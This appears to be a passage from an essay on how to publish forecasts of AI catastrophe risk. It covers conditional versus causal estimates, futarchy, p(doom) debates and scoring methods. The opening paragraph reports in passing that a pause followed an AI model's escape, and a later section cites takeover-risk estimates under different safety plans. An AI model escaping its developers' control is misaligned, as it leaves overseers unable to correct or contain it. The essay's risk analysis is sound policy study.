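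There is little evidence that forecasts of AI catastrophe change policy. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* asserts that such predictions strongly influence companies, policymakers and philanthropists, but gives no evidence. Companies' safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of probabilities, and OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed a model's escape rather than a new forecast. Warnings may well have helped put AI on the political agenda, but that doesn't show that a government would respond more strongly to a forecast of 2% than to one of 1%.

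A forecaster can almost ignore a weak response. Suppose the annual risk is 1.2% when nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers it by only 0.05 points. Publishing 1.2% would reduce the true risk to 1.14%, almost exactly the self-consistent figure. The 0.06-point error is trivial compared with the 200-fold spread of estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey.

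A forecast also changes people's effort less when they know it already assumes they will keep trying. The essay's example is the footballer Mohamed Salah, who doesn't stop trying to score just because forecasters expect Liverpool to win.

Governments could make the problem much worse by tying laws to forecasts. A rule that required emergency controls whenever the official estimate reached 1% would create the jump in response that can make a self-consistent forecast impossible. It would also put the official forecaster under heavy pressure from supporters and opponents of the controls, because publishing 0.99% instead of 1.0% could determine whether the controls came into force.

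## What conditional estimates solve and what they leave open

A forecaster can avoid choosing between the figures by publishing them together. The usual proposal is to publish the risk under each named set of controls, the probability that each set will be in force, and the resulting unconditional forecast.

For the invented example with three possible worlds, the report would list each world's annual risk (2.0%, 1.2% and 0.4%), each world's probability (10%, 20% and 70%), and the forecast of 0.72%.

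Conditional estimates let a forecaster revise the probability of each mitigation scenario separately from the risk under it. After an election, for example, the probabilities may change while the risks stay the same. Two forecasters who disagree can find out whether they disagree about viruses or about politics. If governments react to the report, the probabilities must account for that reaction for the forecast to be self-consistent.

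A regulator can compare the risk under each set of conditions with the legal limit. A funder can see how much would be lost if controls lapsed, but still has to estimate how far a grant would change the probabilities.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates the risk of an AI takeover separately for each plan. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, while Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. A single average would not show this range.

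### The argument over "p(doom)"

People who worry about AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dislikes the habit and suggests instead asking people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

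Yudkowsky's question makes people name the controls, but critics found it hard to answer. The question doesn't specify whether the policy is an international treaty, an American regulation or a change of conduct at a few laboratories. Several policies might be enough together even if none is enough alone. And since no policy brings the risk to zero, people also need to know whether "prevent" means reducing the chance of extinction to 10% or to 1%.

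One writer proposed keeping the probabilities but separating the chance of doom if companies built superintelligent AI soon, with present techniques, from the overall chance. This distinguishes how hard the problem is from how well people will handle it. A critic replied that companies will use whatever techniques exist at the time, so the figure for present techniques could greatly overstate the danger, and readers would mistake it for a forecast. The critic preferred to estimate the risk given both a strategy for reducing it and the underlying facts about how dangerous AI is.

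### Why controls can seem to raise the risk

An estimate of the risk *given that* governments adopt a control doesn't necessarily reflect how adopting it would change the risk. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest taking the vitamin might reduce the risk of death a little.

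Statisticians write P(A|B) for the probability of A in cases where B happens, and P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A if somebody brings B about. The two can differ whenever something else affects both A and B. With AI misuse, the level of danger can affect both the chance of a catastrophe and the chance of mitigation, because governments are more likely to act when the danger is greater.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the dangerous one, AI helps attackers a lot, and governments will probably respond. In the mild one, AI barely helps attackers, and governments probably won't respond.

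| World (invented figures) | Probability of this world | Annual risk without controls | Annual risk with controls | Chance that governments adopt controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50% | 4% | 1% | 90% |
| Mild | 50% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 10% |

The controls remove three-quarters of the risk in either world. But someone who learns only that governments have adopted them should conclude that there is a 90% chance of being in the dangerous world. Someone who learns that governments haven't should put that chance at 10%. The conditional estimates are therefore:

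risk given controls = 90% × 1% + 10% × 0.05% = 0.905%

risk given no controls = 10% × 4% + 90% × 0.2% = 0.58%

To find the causal effect, the forecaster has to keep each world at 50% whether or not governments adopt the controls:

risk if all governments adopt controls = 50% × 1% + 50% × 0.05% = 0.525%

risk if none do = 50% × 4% + 50% × 0.2% = 2.1%

A legislator who compared the conditional estimates, 0.905% with the controls and 0.58% without them, would think that the controls raised the risk by more than half, although adopting them everywhere would cut it from 2.1% to 0.525%. A regulator with a 1% limit might decide that no controls were needed, because 0.58% is below the limit. A grant that made adoption 10 percentage points more likely in both worlds would lower the annual risk by about 0.16 points, but a funder who relied on the conditional estimates would expect the risk to rise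 by 0.03 points.

The conditional estimates are still the right ones for a forecast. Governments adopt controls half the time overall, so the unconditional forecast is the average of 0.905% and 0.58%, or about 0.74%. Averaging the causal figures gives 1.31%, which is too high because it ignores governments' tendency to act where the danger is greatest.

This is a serious problem for the three-part report, because one list of risks can't serve every reader. An insurer needs the conditional figures, while a funder or regulator needs the causal ones. The two sets of figures match only if the forecaster learns nothing else about the risk from the fact that controls were adopted. Otherwise the report should give both and label them.

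The error can also make controls look more effective than they are. Countries with competent governments may be more likely to require DNA screening and to have better police. The risk given screening would then be lower than the risk without it partly because of the police, and a forecaster who attributed the whole difference to screening would overestimate its effect.

### How much the decision reveals

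The problem is best known from debates about futarchy, a proposal to use prediction markets to help make decisions. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A government deciding on a policy would compare the price of a contract that applies only if it adopts the policy with the price of one that applies only if it doesn't.

Dynomight applies the objection to the risk of nuclear war if President Trump sent American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of fighting between American and Russian forces, but also that a president who gave this order might be willing to take other risks. Similarly, an emergency law on AI might suggest that ministers had seen alarming intelligence.

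The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is usually manageable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that market prices don't reflect. In the two-world example, a forecaster who already knew the world was dangerous would give 4% without controls and 1% with them, which is also the correct causal comparison. Hanson therefore recommends making the time of the decision clear and either revealing what the decision-makers know or letting them trade.

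This works better for a vote next week than for a ten-year forecast. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, also by Hanson, describes a problem that arises when new information arrives after traders set prices and then influences the decision. Over ten years this is almost unavoidable, since nobody can reveal today what the AI models of 2030 will be able to do.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) shows that the bias doesn't require anyone to have secret information. In its invented example, everyone knows that the choice of American president doesn't affect the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack on the United States, which is two in seven. But whether the North Korean leader stays in power is connected with both the attack and the election, so the conditional probability of an attack is one in three given one winner and one in four given the other. Voters who followed the market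 would wrongly think that their choice affected the risk.

Anders_H proposes estimating the risk separately for each state of the common cause and weighting the estimates by how likely each state is. The calculation that gave 0.525% and 2.1% used this method. But the number of estimates grows quickly as common causes are added. If five yes-or-no facts about AI affected both the danger and governments' decisions, there would be 32 possible worlds, and forecasters would have to estimate the risk in each one with and without controls, for 64 estimates in all. A reader of the article replied that the number needn't grow so fast when few of the facts influence one another directly. Forecasters might also disagree about which facts to include.

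### Asking for the effect of a control

Forecasters can also estimate a policy's causal effect directly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes tournaments in which forecasters estimate how the chances of various outcomes would change if a policy took effect "immediately (all else constant)". Few governments can act immediately, but the assumption means forecasters don't have to consider when and why a policy would pass. The paper's example is a steep carbon tax that might work well but look useless in ordinary conditional forecasts, because politicians would adopt it only after Florida was under water.

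Karger and colleagues compare this estimate with a baseline "in the actual world with no policy interventions". The baseline needs careful definition, because governments in the actual world may adopt the policy anyway. In the two-world example, guaranteed adoption lowers the risk by 1.575 percentage points compared with no adoption, which is the value of the controls to society. Compared with the unconditional forecast, it lowers the risk by only about 0.22 points, which is what a campaigner would achieve by making adoption certain.

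A question about DNA screening might therefore read as follows:

*Suppose that on 1 January 2028 all major economies begin to enforce a rule that DNA manufacturers must screen every order and customer, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI has become. Everything before that date happens as it otherwise would have, and people may react to the rule afterwards. What is the chance that someone deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2030? What is the chance if, for equally unrelated reasons, no major economy enforces such a rule before 2031?*

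If the question says the rule was adopted for unrelated reasons, the forecaster won't treat its adoption as evidence of danger. The question also has to allow for later reactions to the rule. Otherwise, a forecaster could take "all else constant" to mean that attackers never look for a manufacturer outside the major economies and that companies never become complacent.

The difference between the two answers is the value of the control, which Karger and colleagues call absolute risk mitigation. They prefer this measure to a proportional reduction because halving a risk of one in 1,000 prevents much more harm than halving a risk of one in 100,000. Funders can compare policies by dividing each one's absolute risk mitigation by its cost, but the most efficient policy isn't always the best choice. In one of their examples, a $1 million policy reduces risk by 1%, a $100 million policy by 2% and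 a $1 billion policy by 5%. The $1 million policy is by far the most efficient, but a government that had $100 million to spend and could adopt only one policy should prefer the $100 million one.

### Conditions that never occur

If a forecaster estimates the risk with and without a law, and the law passes, nobody will find out whether the estimate without it was right. Conditional prediction markets refund bets whose condition isn't met. Forecasters can therefore make extreme claims about unlikely conditions with little risk to their reputations. If a campaigner says that the annual risk would be 50% without a law that has a 95% chance of passing, there is only a 5% chance that anyone can test the claim. The claim may also help the law pass, which would make a test even less likely.

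A conditional estimate of a rare catastrophe is hard to check even when its condition is met. A year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the annual risk is 0.4% or 1.2%, so it barely helps distinguish a good forecast from one that is three times too high.

Refunds can also distort the estimates. Dynomight imagines a market that will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and refund bets on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader might pay more for a bet on coin B, because if other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. Similarly, an uncertain safeguard could look better in such a market than a slightly more effective one that people understand well.

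Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe if the market cancels bets below a certain price. One commenter objected that the market could still choose the best option, because traders have less incentive to overpay for an option when their bid might cause the market to choose it.

Decision-makers can get evidence about an option they would normally avoid by occasionally choosing it at random. Hanson suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. A reader pointed out that the forecasts would then have to be conditional on a *random* rejection, since an ordinary rejection is still evidence about the proposal.

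Few people would want a government to decide at random whether to cancel DNA screening, and there would be too few such decisions to learn much about epidemics. A company could more safely apply a small extra check to randomly chosen users and count how many dangerous requests got through. This would measure one factor in the chain from attempt to catastrophe. But randomisation works only for people who agree to it, as a comment on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* points out. For example, a government can't make a foreign developer decide at random whether to release a model's weights.

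Karger and colleagues accept that nobody can objectively settle what would have happened under a different policy. They instead propose reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median estimate. The teams get their scores within days instead of decades. If neither team has an easier way to predict the other's estimate, each should do best by working out the most plausible answer. However, the method rewards agreement with other careful people, and Karger and colleagues concede that both teams may share a misconception.

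### Choosing and quoting the conditions

If a condition is vague, forecasters have to imagine the controls themselves, as the experts in the Delphi study did with "pragmatic" mitigations. A condition should state who must do what, by when, and how well the authorities enforce it. But the more precise a condition is, the less likely it is to be met exactly. If the condition is a law that covers DNA orders longer than 50 nucleotides and the legislature chooses 60, the forecast no longer applies. A minimum requirement is usually better, such as a law that covers at least all orders longer than 200.

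A forecaster also has to limit the number of conditions. Ten controls that can each be present or absent make 1,024 possible sets, so a readable report has to group them into three or four. Karger and colleagues offer a measure that could help with this, the Evidence Ratio. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, it is:

Evidence Ratio = difference between the average estimates with and without the condition ÷ average spread of estimates within each case

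Suppose forecasters' estimates average 0.4% if a law passes and 1.2% if it doesn't. If the standard deviation in each case is 0.4 percentage points, the ratio is 2. If it is 1.6 points, the ratio is 0.5, because the standard deviation is twice the difference the forecasters expect the law to make. Karger and colleagues give the result of a baseball championship as an example of a condition with a ratio close to zero. A high ratio shows that a condition is informative but not that it reduces the risk, so someone who used the ratio to choose policies could make the same mistake as the legislator in the two-world example.

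A campaigner can quote only the 2.0% risk without AI-specific controls, and a minister only the 0.4% risk with stronger ones. Keeping the report short makes such selective quotation harder. Rob Bensinger has tried more detailed surveys of opinion on AI risk, including a 2023 chart with many separate questions, but most readers will remember only one or two numbers.

Even a number quoted with its condition can mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This bewildered experts, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They would require a figure about a thousand times lower.

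### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any such probabilities in public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers rely on records of similar events, but no past event is similar enough to this one. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

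In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to believe about catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. On their assumptions, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with 95% confidence using a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score. Karger and colleagues favour logarithmic scoring for rare catastrophes because it sets no limit on the penalty for calling an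 event impossible when it then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty encourages forecasters to choose the high end of their range. They also doubt that it helps to use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates. With so little evidence, more effort may not bring forecasters closer to the truth, and they can easily copy the medians from earlier tournaments.

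The three-part report seems to make matters worse, because it replaces one doubtful number with three risks and three probabilities, and the causal version needs still more estimates. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* warns that errors compound when forecasters multiply many estimates together. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Trump won the nomination, and Silver probably hadn't accounted for how much success at one stage improves the chances at the next.

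The wording of a question can matter even more. The same article describes surveys that asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

A single figure of 0.72% rests on the same kinds of guesses as a set of conditional estimates, so writing those guesses down reveals uncertainty that was already there. The unconditional forecast is an average of the conditional risks, so it can't be lower than the smallest or higher than the largest. Uncertainty compounds mainly within each conditional risk, where the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the stages of an attack.

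The objection is also weaker for misuse than for extinction. Researchers can count people with laboratory training, test whether novices can make a virus and measure how often a filter fails. But they can't measure how many people would attempt an attack with a future model, so the final probability still depends heavily on judgement.

Conditional estimates help most with decisions that don't depend on the overall level of risk. If the forecaster in the two-world example has overstated every risk tenfold, adopting the controls everywhere would cut the annual risk from 0.21% to 0.0525%. That is still a three-quarters reduction, so the controls would still be better than an equally expensive measure that halved the same risk. But the risk without controls would now be well below the regulator's 1% limit. And if the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the controls would be worth about $160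 million a year instead of $1.6 billion. Spending $50 million a year on them would make sense on either estimate, but spending $500 million would make sense only on the higher one.

A government can therefore calculate how high the risk without a control would have to be for the control to pay for itself. For a control that costs $50 million a year, this threshold is about 0.07%. Officials then only need to judge whether the risk exceeds this threshold, which is much easier than choosing between 0.21% and 2.1%. They still have to trust the estimate that the control removes three-quarters of the risk.

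Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar but stricter recommendation, that policies should suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, so they would reject them. One reader replied that policies should also do some good if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat overestimating and underestimating the risk as equivalent errors, because they think a democratic government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rest on a guess. On that view, if the government forbade a developer to release a model's weights, the developer could reject all the numbers in a three-part report, however clearly the forecaster had stated the conditions.
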